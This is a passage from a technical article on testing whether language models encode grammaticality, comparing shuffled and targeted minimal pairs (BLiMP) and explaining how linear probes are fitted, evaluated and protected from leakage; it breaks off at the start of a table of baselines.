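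The examples in the table contain other clues. The deletion left a space before the comma. The permutation left "you" uncapitalized at the start of the sentence and "Have" capitalized in the middle. A probe could use any of these clues to detect that a sentence was altered, whether or not the result is ungrammatical.

The recipe also doesn't exempt the final punctuation mark, so insertions can fall after it and the five-token window can include it. In a 20-token sentence, an inserted word would land after the full stop about one time in seven, and a permutation would move the full stop about one time in 20. The probe would then read the hidden state of an ordinary word instead of the full stop. By this estimate, the problem affects roughly 6% of all the damaged sentences, too few to account for the probe's success. Such clues also can't explain why the probe scores above chance on BLiMP,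 because its minimal pairs don't contain them.

The researchers checked their labels by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 original and 5,000 damaged sentences. It classified 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged sentences as acceptable. The figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be a coincidence if the model judged each sentence separately. They would always add up to 100% if it picked the better sentence from each pair, but the paper describes the check as a judgement of acceptability. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that about one label in 16 is wrong in each group. Some of these disagreements may be Claude's errors, and acceptability isn't quite the same as grammaticality.

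Wang and colleagues pool the three kinds of damage in both this check and their probe's scores. Their results therefore don't show how well a probe does on the permuted sentences alone, or whether permutation leaves more sentences grammatical than insertion does.

### What shuffled text can still contain

Shuffled text can retain more information about word order than it appears to. Researchers discovered this by studying models trained on such text, in work that is now mainly of historical interest.

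Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model that learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. They started with the same books and Wikipedia articles for every version but altered the text differently for each. For one version, they shuffled the words in every sentence so that none stayed in its original position. For others, they shuffled each sentence but kept blocks of two, three or four words together. For the last, they replaced the text with words drawn at random according to their frequency, keeping names whole.

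The researchers then trained each version further, using normal text, on tests of language understanding such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The version first trained on fully shuffled sentences scored 3.3 points below the normal one on average, while the version first trained on random words scored 18 points below. Sinha and colleagues concluded that such models succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together.

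Two other tests are more informative about grammar. One is bigram shift, which applies a classifier to each version's final hidden states. The other measures how often the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Chance is 50% on both.

| Training text | Bigram shift | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 91% |
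| Shuffled blocks of four words | 76% | 67% |
| Shuffled blocks of three words | 77% | 65% |
| Shuffled blocks of two words | 75% | 61% |
| Shuffled single words | 58% | 59% |
| Random words | 57% | 65% |

A model trained on text in which only pairs of words kept their normal order came within seven points of the normal model on bigram shift, but trailed it by 30 points on agreement. Detecting swapped neighbours with high accuracy evidently requires little more than familiarity with short sequences. But on a second set of agreement sentences, with random words substituted, the normal model scored only 69%, and some of the models trained on shuffled text did as well.

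*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, by Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), tests whether the shuffled versions had learned without word order. RoBERTa adds a vector to each token to mark its position, and learns these vectors during training. If the text carried no information about order, the model could not tell neighbouring positions from distant ones, and the vectors should show no pattern. In the shuffled versions, however, the vectors for nearby positions resembled each other, much as they do in a normal model.

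Ravishankar and colleagues traced this to three sources by training much smaller models on 100,000 sentences.

- The original shuffle had moved whole words before the tokenizer split them. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, and a model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

- Some pairs of neighbouring words survive any random shuffle, and in short sentences they are a substantial share of the total.

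- Sentence length is related to word choice. "Thank", for example, often occurs in short formulas such as "thank you". A weak pattern remained even when the researchers shuffled the pieces of words, and it vanished when they replaced every piece with a random one drawn by frequency. It returned when they drew the words of short and long sentences from two different distributions.

They also trained a classifier to tell from the hidden states which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 82% of the time for the normal model, 66% for the model trained on shuffled words and 50% for one without position vectors. This is weaker evidence that the shuffled model had learned about English word order, because the classifier was applied to unshuffled sentences and the model receives each word's position as input. The hidden states could simply have retained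 those positions.

Despite these findings, keeping words intact is an advantage in shuffled pairs, because both members then have the same correctly spelled words and differ only in word order. Intact words are a problem when the goal is to train a model without any information about order, because they leak some of it. Word pairs that survive the shuffle do matter here, since they make some copies milder than others of the same length. Researchers can count the surviving word pairs and either redraw the mildest copies or report results for mild and severe copies separately.

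### What goes missing along with the grammar

A shuffled copy that passes every check still differs from its original in more than grammaticality. Shuffling breaks up familiar sequences such as "on the table", and a probe could detect that without any information about grammar. The problem can be worse with well-known sources because the model's training data may include the entire original, as is likely for out-of-copyright books.

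Shuffling also destroys meaning. "The key to the cabinets is on the table" describes a situation, but shuffling it into "Table the is to cabinets on key the the" leaves no coherent statement, though a reader might guess the original. If hidden states differ between coherent and incoherent text, a probe can separate the two members of a pair by coherence.

A milder shuffle preserves more of the meaning. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Francis Mollica and others (2020), in which sentences with a disturbed word order produced about the same response in the brain's language areas as normal ones, as long as words that belong together stayed close. When the shuffle moved those words far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words. A five-word window or a high value of θ therefore keeps the two members of a pair closer in meaning than a full permutation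 does. Any change of order still breaks at least some familiar word sequences. Separating grammar from familiarity and meaning takes further tests, with sentences in which grammaticality varies independently of the other two.

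## Building pairs that break one rule

Targeted minimal pairs break only one rule, so they keep most of the meaning and most of the familiar word sequences that shuffling destroys. They take more work to make than shuffled pairs because someone has to choose the rules and figure out where each one applies.

### Filling in templates

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is now the standard English collection, with 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each. For each dataset, linguists wrote a template that sets the order of the phrases in both sentences. A program then filled the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, using labels on each entry to give verbs suitable subjects and objects. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of entries and differ in at most one. In some datasets, only the order differs.

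| Phenomenon | Datasets | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Verbs and their subjects and objects | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| What a pronoun can refer to | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Words that take an infinitive | 5 | Rachel was apt to talk to Alicia. | Rachel was exciting to talk to Alicia. |
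| Agreement within noun phrases | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Omitted nouns | 2 | Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several. | Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big. |
| Gaps left by question words | 7 | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
| Irregular verb forms | 2 | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. |
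| Islands (phrases that question words can't leave) | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Words for quantities, such as "many" and "all" | 4 | There aren't many lights darkening. | There aren't all lights darkening. |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |

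Templates can produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) criticises BLiMP for this and for the similar structure of its sentences. The oddness matters less than it might seem, because both sentences in a pair share it. The similarity is more of a problem for probes, since a probe trained on a single dataset may learn something true only of that dataset's template.

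Some researchers have instead switched verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural, which keeps the text natural but tests only agreement. Others have machine-translated sentences into another language and back. This produces varied errors, but researchers can't control which rules are broken or how many.

To check BLiMP's labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each dataset. The majority agreed with the label for 96.4% of pairs, and individual answers matched it 88.6% of the time. They dropped two further datasets because the majority disagreed with more than one of the five labels. This check catches templates that usually produce wrong labels, but a template that mislabels one pair in ten would still pass about 92% of the time.

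The check also measures acceptability, which can differ from grammaticality. Individual agreement was only 61% for an island dataset that includes "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" as a supposedly grammatical sentence. The labels assume mainstream American English, so "Suzy don't lie" would count as an error in BLiMP, although it is normal in some dialects.

### Marking where the sentence goes wrong

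Some pairs have a clear critical region, the word or words that rule out any grammatical continuation of the ungrammatical sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", it is "likes". Li and Kim use annotations of critical regions, which are available for 40 of the 67 datasets.

Such pairs come in two kinds. The critical word can differ after identical beginnings, as in "The cat eats mice" and "The cat eat mice", or stay the same after different beginnings, as in "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eats mice". The second kind is convenient for probing because a difference between the hidden states at "eats" can't come from the identity of that word, though it can still come from the difference between "cat" and "cats".

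The word just before the critical region provides a control. Both sentences are still grammatical at that point, so a probe for grammaticality should fail there. The control is informative only when the sentences begin differently, because identical beginnings produce identical hidden states. If a probe succeeds at "cats" in "The cats eats mice", it has detected something other than the error.

Marking the critical region also lets researchers exclude the effect of later words. "Are numerous" is a far more common sequence than "is numerous", so a model might give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" even if it didn't favour "are" after "the cats". Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence probabilities with probabilities at the critical word and found broadly similar results when they averaged over many datasets, though the results differed for some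 individual datasets.

### Balancing the words

"The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" differ by one word, so a probe could separate them by detecting "itself". Shuffled pairs don't have this problem because both sentences contain the same words. One BLiMP dataset pairs "Even these trucks have ever slowed" with a grammatical sentence that has "often" instead of "ever". A score that only checks for "ever" would have an AUC of 1 on such pairs, but exactly 0.5 on shuffled pairs.

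BLiMP's early results show how misleading this can be. One dataset contrasts "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" with a version that replaces "that" with "who", which is ungrammatical because the clause is already complete. Another contrasts "Nina has learned who most men sound like" with a version that replaces "who" with "that", which is ungrammatical because "like" then has no object. A model that simply prefers "that" does well on the first dataset and badly on the second.

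| | "That" is correct | "Who" is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequence counts | 83% | 18% | 50.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 56% | 76.5% |
| People | 97% | 77% | 87% |

The first row is for a model that predicts each word from the previous four. Its average accuracy across the two datasets is at chance, so its 83% on one of them is not good evidence that it knows a rule.

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every word form appears equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For subject–verb agreement, the smallest version combines two forms of a noun with two forms of a verb. Suppose a score adds 2 points for "cat", 3 for "sleeps" and nothing for "cats" or "sleep". The grammatical sentences "The cat sleeps" and "The cats sleep" score 5 and 0, while the ungrammatical "The cat sleep" and "The cats sleeps" score 2 and 3, so both pairs average 2.5.

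| | sleeps | sleep |
|---|---|---|
| The cat | 5 (grammatical) | 2 (ungrammatical) |
| The cats | 3 (ungrammatical) | 0 (grammatical) |

With only the top row, the grammatical sentence gets 5 and the ungrammatical one gets 2, so the score looks perfect. With both rows, the grammatical sentence scores higher in one pair and lower in the other. The grammatical and ungrammatical sentences both average 2.5, and the AUC for the four sentences is 0.5.

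The same holds for any number of points. If the noun contributes a or a′ and the verb b or b′, the two grammatical sentences add up to (a + b) + (a′ + b′), and the two ungrammatical ones have the same total. A linear probe also adds up contributions, so if the hidden state at the full stop were just a sum of separate contributions from the words, no linear probe could do better than 50% paired accuracy on complete sets of this kind. A higher score therefore means that the model has combined information about the noun and the verb.

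The model might only have learned that "cat sleeps" is a familiar sequence. Adding a second noun controls for this. "The cat near the dog sleeps" has eight versions, one for each combination of singular and plural nouns and verb. Each pairing of the second noun with the verb, such as "dog sleeps", appears in one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so only the relation between the first noun and the verb shows which sentences are grammatical.

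Some rules don't allow this balance. Combining "only" or "even" with "often" or "ever" in "Only Bill would often complain" gives four sentences, of which just one, "Even Bill would ever complain", is ungrammatical. Researchers can instead measure how much the score falls when "ever" replaces "often" after "only", and compare that with the fall after "even". If each word contributed a fixed amount to the score, the two falls would be equal, so a larger fall after "even" shows that the score depends on the combination. For islands, Warstadt and colleagues recommend a design of this kind that varies whether there is an island and whether the sentence tries to move a question word out of it.

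BLiMP is only partly crossed. Where possible, it includes complementary datasets, such as one that changes the noun in "that chair" and another that changes "that". In some of its pairs, both sentences contain the same words, as in "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" and "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" These pairs control vocabulary as exactly as shuffled pairs do, but contain a single known violation.

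Subtracting the average hidden state for each token, as Li and Kim do, does not fully replace crossing. At the critical region, the subtraction removes the identity of the critical word. But if that word occurred only in ungrammatical sentences, the subtraction would also remove anything the hidden states shared across those sentences, including any sign of ungrammaticality. The method works best when each critical word occurs in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

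### Holding the message constant

Balancing the words does not explain why a comparison of probabilities within a pair should reveal grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues give a formal argument for this. It turns the two influences on probability, message and error, into variables: m is the message, and g is 1 if the wording is correct and 0 if it contains an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all messages and both values of g:

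P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. They count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" convey different messages. In their theory, a string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message and ungrammatical if it can only arise through an error.

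They also assume that errors are rare, that their probability ε is about the same for every message, and that an erroneous string tends to be close to the correct one. With these and a few further assumptions, Hu and colleagues derive approximations for a grammatical sentence s and its ungrammatical partner s′:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The term A depends on how many different errors are possible and on how common the messages of similar sentences are. The theory treats A as constant across pairs. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m), so the difference within a pair depends on the error, not on the message.

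Suppose ε is 1/100 and A is 1/10. Each grammatical sentence is then 1,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical partner. Now suppose one pair's message is 10,000 times rarer than another's. The rarer pair's grammatical sentence is still 1,000 times as probable as its partner, but only a tenth as probable as the other pair's ungrammatical sentence.

In a good pair, therefore, the ungrammatical member has a single error and a clear intended message. This can be hard even with a one-word change. "The moon emerge" is one edit away from "The moons emerge", but also from "The moon emerges", which has a much more common message. The ungrammatical string gets some of its probability from that message, which makes the comparison with "The moons emerge" unfair. In the theory's terms, A is unusually large for this pair. A crossed set doesn't remove the imbalance, but it includes the reverse case, so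 researchers can see whether a model's errors all favour the more common message.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues test three predictions of this theory on roughly 204,000 English pairs and 76,000 Chinese pairs. They use GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for the English pairs, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for the Chinese pairs.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in both languages. As they expected, the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less alike in meaning, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. This is evidence against the idea that probability tracks grammaticality alone. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because two sentences with nearly the same words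 and length would have similar probabilities under almost any theory.

The second prediction is that, if the message cancels out within a pair, pairs with a larger gap in log-probability will also have a larger gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The researchers used existing ratings on a seven-point scale for 1,883 English pairs from a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs based on a textbook. They first removed the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most, including one that paired a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

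The gaps were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, as predicted, but Chinese showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the problem lay with the Chinese models. The small sample may also be the reason, since only about 160 Chinese pairs remained, or about 16 in each of the ten groups into which the researchers sorted pairs by similarity.

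The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. In the theory, a grammatical sentence is only more probable than an unrelated ungrammatical one if its message isn't too much rarer. The prediction matches the English results described earlier, in which the models did much better on pairs than on the pooled sentences. Of the five scores Hu and colleagues tried, the best were the average log-probability per token and a version of it that also corrects for word frequency.

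The theory implies that loosely matched pairs can lead researchers to underestimate what a model has learned about grammar. If the two sentences convey different messages, the model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical one because its message is more common. Hu and colleagues make this criticism of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' study.

### The dispute over pairwise comparison

In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The models did little better than chance and changed their answers when asked again. A group that included Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, two of the researchers behind the theory above, then compared probabilities on minimal pairs and concluded that models agree with people on important grammatical constructions. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella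 object that this holds people and models to different standards.

Their main argument is that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison differs from people. If probability indicated grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The three researchers looked for such a threshold in 13 models, using BLiMP and their own sentences. The best threshold classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

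Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this failure. Training rewards a model for predicting real text, so its probabilities have to reflect how common different messages are. They add that a fair test has to suit what it tests, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière describe a related mistake they call auxiliary oversight, which is overlooking other demands of a task that can make a model fail even though it has the ability being tested.

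Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs doesn't show that a model's probabilities can classify single sentences, and the low AUCs that Hu and colleagues report support them. But Hu and colleagues also show that, under plausible assumptions, a model could learn the grammar well and still have no probability threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The lack of such a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

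The squirrel analogy doesn't answer the whole objection, because people do judge single sentences, and a test on pairs can't show whether a model has anything that would support such a judgement. A probe can test this more directly because it scores one sentence at a time. Researchers can also hold people and models to the same standard by giving people the pairwise task, as Warstadt and colleagues did. In 2019, individual people scored 88.6% on BLiMP and GPT-2 scored 81.5%.

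### What each kind of pair controls

| | Shuffled pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | All the words, their frequencies and the sentence length | Most of the words and their order, and nearly all of the message |
| Left free | Meaning, familiar word sequences and the number of rules broken | Usually one word, with its frequency and number of tokens |
| Misleading clue | Unfamiliar word sequences | The changed word itself |
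| Remedy | Milder shuffles that keep short phrases together | A crossed design |

A study needs both shuffled and targeted pairs because a clue that works on one kind often fails on the other. A score based only on which words occur can be perfect on an uncrossed set of targeted pairs but is at chance on shuffled ones. Familiarity with short sequences is a strong clue to shuffling, but the model based on five-word sequences scored only 61% on BLiMP as a whole. It did much better on local errors, choosing the right form in about 87% of pairs when "that" or "those" stood next to its noun, but only about 53% when an adjective came between them, as in "those lucky guys". Targeted pairs therefore control for familiar sequences best when other words separate the parts that have to agree.

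## Reading the hidden states and scoring the separation

For a ten-token sentence, Llama-3.1-8B computes 320 hidden states, one for each token at each of its 32 layers. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A probe usually reads only one of the 320, so researchers have to choose a token and a layer before they fit the probe.

### Which token

Part of the case for reading the hidden state at the full stop comes from an experiment on truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had Llama-2 models label statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." as true or false. They replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a version with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE". Some of the influential states were at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The others were at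 the statement's last word and full stop, which suggests that information about the whole statement collects there.

Reading the hidden states at the last word is riskier than reading them at the full stop. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the states sometimes clustered by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether or not they were true.

The hidden state at the critical region shows whether the model registers an error as soon as it occurs, while the state at the full stop shows whether any trace of the error lasts to the end of the sentence. Li and Kim read both, and average the hidden states when the critical region has several tokens.

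Averaging over the whole sentence tends to dilute the signal. If the error is at the seventh of ten tokens, the first six hidden states carry no information about it, so averaging over all ten reduces the typical difference at the last four tokens to 40% of its size. In the middle layers of many models, the first token's hidden state is also far larger than the rest and can dominate the average unless researchers leave it out.

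Averages are still a useful check on shuffled pairs. At the embedding layer, before the model has combined any tokens, both sentences in a pair have the same average. This holds even in models that add a vector for each position, because both sentences fill the same positions. If a probe can use these averages to separate the sentences in each pair, their tokens don't match.

Li and Kim also tested their probes at the token just before the critical region, where a probe should fail. The probes there scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above probes fitted to shuffled labels. Li and Kim used this range to set a margin for noise, and count a probe as successful only if it beats the shuffled-label probes by at least five points.

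### Which layer

Wang and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer using 80% of their original and damaged sentences, and kept the layer with the highest AUC on the other 20%. They did not use BLiMP or the other benchmarks to choose the layer. The best layers were mostly near the middle, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports that probes for truth are most accurate in the middle layers.

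Choosing the layer on the test set would inflate the score. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contained any relevant information, and a researcher reported the accuracy of whichever layer did best on 200 test sentences. If the layers' scores were independent, that accuracy would average about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring layers tend to score alike, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still favour models with more layers.

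Li and Kim use the final layer of every model. This rules out selection effects from choosing a layer but probably lowers accuracy, since the final layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token and may keep less information about the sentence so far. They say that not tuning the layer is one reason their accuracies are generally lower than those of Wang and colleagues.

### Centring

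Li and Kim subtract each token's average, which removes the token's identity. If there are equally many grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the subtraction also puts zero roughly halfway between the two groups, so their probe can label a sentence grammatical whenever its score is positive.

Centring makes each label depend on the other sentences in the collection. If a researcher centred a collection that contained only grammatical sentences, their scores would average zero and the probe would label about half of them ungrammatical. This is relevant to the objection that people can judge a sentence on its own, because the probe can label a single sentence only if the averages come from other sentences. Paired accuracy and AUC avoid the problem when every sentence ends in the same token, since subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change which sentence scores higher.

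Wang and colleagues instead subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed from the training sentences alone. Dividing puts all dimensions on the same scale, which matters for the penalty on large weights described below.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression, which Wang and colleagues use, turns a hidden state h into a probability that the sentence is grammatical:

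p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. Each of the N training sentences has a label y, which is 1 if it is grammatical and 0 if not. The best weights minimise

J = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength α. The simplest way to find the minimum is as follows:

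1. Start with every weight and b at zero, so that p is 0.5 for every sentence.
2. Compute p for each sentence, and from it the error p − y.
3. Subtract η · [(1/N) Σ (p − y)h + 2αw] from w, and η · (1/N) Σ (p − y) from b, where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.
5. Do all this for several values of α, and keep the one that works best on sentences set aside for the purpose.

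Wang and colleagues try eight values of α, from 1/4 to 32. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever a probe could separate the training sentences perfectly, because larger weights would always raise the probability it gives the correct answers.

The mass-mean probe, which Li and Kim use, needs no repetition:

1. Compute μ₁, the average hidden state of the grammatical training sentences, and μ₀, the average for the ungrammatical ones.
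2. Set θ = μ₁ − μ₀.
3. Score a new sentence as θ·h, and call it grammatical if the score is above the midpoint, θ·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

With equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the first step of logistic regression moves w exactly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀. The mass-mean probe uses this direction unchanged, while logistic regression keeps adjusting it to correct the remaining mistakes.

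An example with two-dimensional hidden states shows the difference. Suppose a sentence's content moves its hidden state left or right, and its grammaticality moves it diagonally, by (1, 1) if it is grammatical and (−1, −1) if it is not. Take three pairs of sentences, where content shifts both sentences in a pair horizontally by −4, 0 or 4, respectively.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
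| Grammatical hidden state | (−3, 1) | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Ungrammatical hidden state | (−5, −1) | (−1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Mass-mean scores | −4 and −12 | 4 and −4 | 12 and 4 |
| Vertical coordinate alone | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

The averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so θ is (2, 2), which points along the diagonal on which grammaticality moves the hidden states. The mass-mean probe ranks every pair correctly, but with its threshold at zero it classifies only four of the six sentences correctly, and its AUC is 0.78. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty relies almost entirely on the vertical coordinate, which separates all six.

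Logistic regression classifies better here, but its direction is a worse description of how grammaticality changes the hidden states. Marks and Tegmark give this as a reason to prefer the mass-mean probe for identifying a direction. They also describe a corrected version of the probe for classifying sentences like those in the training set. It multiplies θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which measures how the hidden states vary within each class. This reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot for reasons other than grammaticality. In the example, the horizontal variance within each class is 10.7. If the vertical variance were 0.1, the corrected direction would be about (0.19, 20), which is almost vertical.

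*How Context Shapes Truth* compared probes for truth and found that logistic regression and a similar linear method were the most accurate, while mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate.

### Content cancels in the average but not in the score

Matched pairs help a mass-mean probe by cancelling the content that the two sentences share. Suppose the grammatical sentence in pair i has hidden state cᵢ + g plus noise, and its partner has cᵢ plus noise, where cᵢ represents the shared content and g is the effect of grammaticality. If the training set contains both members of every pair, each cᵢ occurs once in μ₁ and once in μ₀, so the subtraction removes it and θ is g plus a little averaged noise.

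Unmatched sentences leave much more of their content in θ. Suppose the content varies independently in each of 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of s. With 800 unrelated sentences in each class, the difference between the two average contents has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096 / 800) × s, or 3.2s. Unless g is longer than that, θ consists mostly of chance differences in content. Real hidden states vary mostly along a few dimensions, so the difference in average content is usually smaller, but matching removes it entirely.

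Even with matching, the score of a new sentence depends on its content, because the score θ·h includes θ·cᵢ. Two grammatical sentences with different contents can therefore score very differently. In the example above, the three grammatical sentences score −4, 4 and 12, and their ungrammatical partners each score 8 points less. The third partner therefore scores 4, the same as the second grammatical sentence and higher than the first.

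All this assumes that grammaticality adds the same vector to every sentence. If shuffling moves different sentences in different directions, those shifts also partly cancel in θ, and the probe detects only the component they share.

### Why paired accuracy can be 0.99 and AUC 0.64

A simple model shows how far paired accuracy and AUC can diverge. Grammaticality raises a sentence's score by d. The content shared by the two sentences in a pair adds a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s, and noise specific to each sentence adds another with standard deviation e.

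Within a pair, the content cancels. The difference between the two scores has a mean of d and a variance of 2e². Between unrelated sentences, the content differs too, and the variance is 2(s² + e²). If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

paired accuracy = Φ(d / (√2 · e))

AUC = Φ(d / √(2(s² + e²)))

With d = 1 and e = 0.3, paired accuracy is 0.99 however much the content varies. The AUC depends heavily on it.

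| Spread of content, s | Paired accuracy | AUC | Accuracy with the best single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 55% |

Psychologists face the same choice when they measure people before and after a treatment. *Publication bias in psychology* points out that the standardised effect can look much larger when researchers calculate it from each person's change, especially if the before and after scores are strongly correlated.

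String probability behaves much like the row for s = 2. For BLiMP pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", Wang and colleagues report that the average log-probability per token gives a paired accuracy of 0.98 to 0.99 in their six language models, but an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.69. In the simple model, these figures imply that content varies four to six times as much as noise. The simple model's 60% accuracy with a single threshold is close to the 55% to 61% that Leivada, Günther and Dentella found for string probabilities. A measure can have accuracy this low with a single threshold and still rank 99% of pairs correctly.

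The two measures together can also show how one score improves on another. On the same pairs, the probe for Gemma-2-9B has a paired accuracy of 0.98 and an AUC of 0.93. Its paired accuracy is no higher than that of string probability, so its much higher AUC must come from being less affected by content. In the simple model, the probe's score would vary about as much with content as with noise.

These estimates are rough. The effect d surely varies between pairs, and a paired accuracy near 1 leaves so few errors that rounding affects the result.

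The published margins of error also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for BLiMP are at most 0.01 wide because the collection has 134,000 sentences. But these sentences come from only 67 datasets, most of them built from a single template, so the scores could change much more with new templates than with new sentences from the old ones.

### Why training scores are worthless

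Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how many ways of labelling N points a linear classifier can reproduce perfectly. For points in D dimensions and a classifier with an adjustable threshold, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the ones that give diagonally opposite corners the same label.

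When N is no larger than D + 1, the formula gives 2^N, which is every possible labelling. Li and Kim usually fit a probe to 1,600 sentences, and the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest Llama model they test, have 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier could therefore separate those 1,600 hidden states perfectly even with randomly assigned labels. With the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it could do so for about 6% of labellings. Cover's result requires that the points have no special alignment, and identical hidden states with opposite labels would break that condition.

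A mass-mean probe's training score can be very misleading even though the probe doesn't search for a perfect separation, because each training sentence contributes to the average of its own class. If the dimensions were independent and varied equally, the probe's training accuracy on random labels would be about Φ(√(D/N)), or 95% for 4,096 dimensions and 1,600 sentences. On new sentences with random labels, either method would be right half the time.

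### Keeping twins together

Testing a probe on new sentences isn't enough if the other member of each pair is in the training set. For example, a probe might learn only which topics occurred in grammatical training sentences. If the training set contains a grammatical sentence about beekeeping and the test set contains its shuffled copy, the probe will wrongly label the copy grammatical.

The effect can push accuracy far below chance. If a researcher draws 1,600 training sentences at random from 1,000 pairs, about 80% of the remaining 400 have their twin in the training set. A probe that gives each of these sentences its twin's label gets all of them wrong. It gets about half of the others right by chance, so its accuracy is about 10%. A probe that detects grammar but also memorizes content would score between 10% and what it would score from grammar alone, and a researcher might conclude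 that the model has only a weak signal.

The remedy is to keep both sentences of a pair together, in either training or testing. *Machine Learning Classification to Identify the Stage of Brain-Computer Interface Therapy* does the same with stroke patients, keeping each patient's measurements from before and after treatment together to avoid "twinning" bias. Li and Kim describe drawing 1,600 of a dataset's 2,000 sentences at random. If the draw ignored pairs, their scores for probes trained and tested on the same dataset may be too low. Most of their probes are unaffected because they were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

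Splitting by pair still allows the opposite error, in which similar sentences with the same label inflate the score. If "The cats licked itself" is in the training set and "The dogs licked itself" is in the test set, a probe can classify the second correctly by memorizing "licked itself".

### Baselines

A score on new sentences still needs something to compare it with. Each baseline below tests a different explanation.

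| Baseline | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
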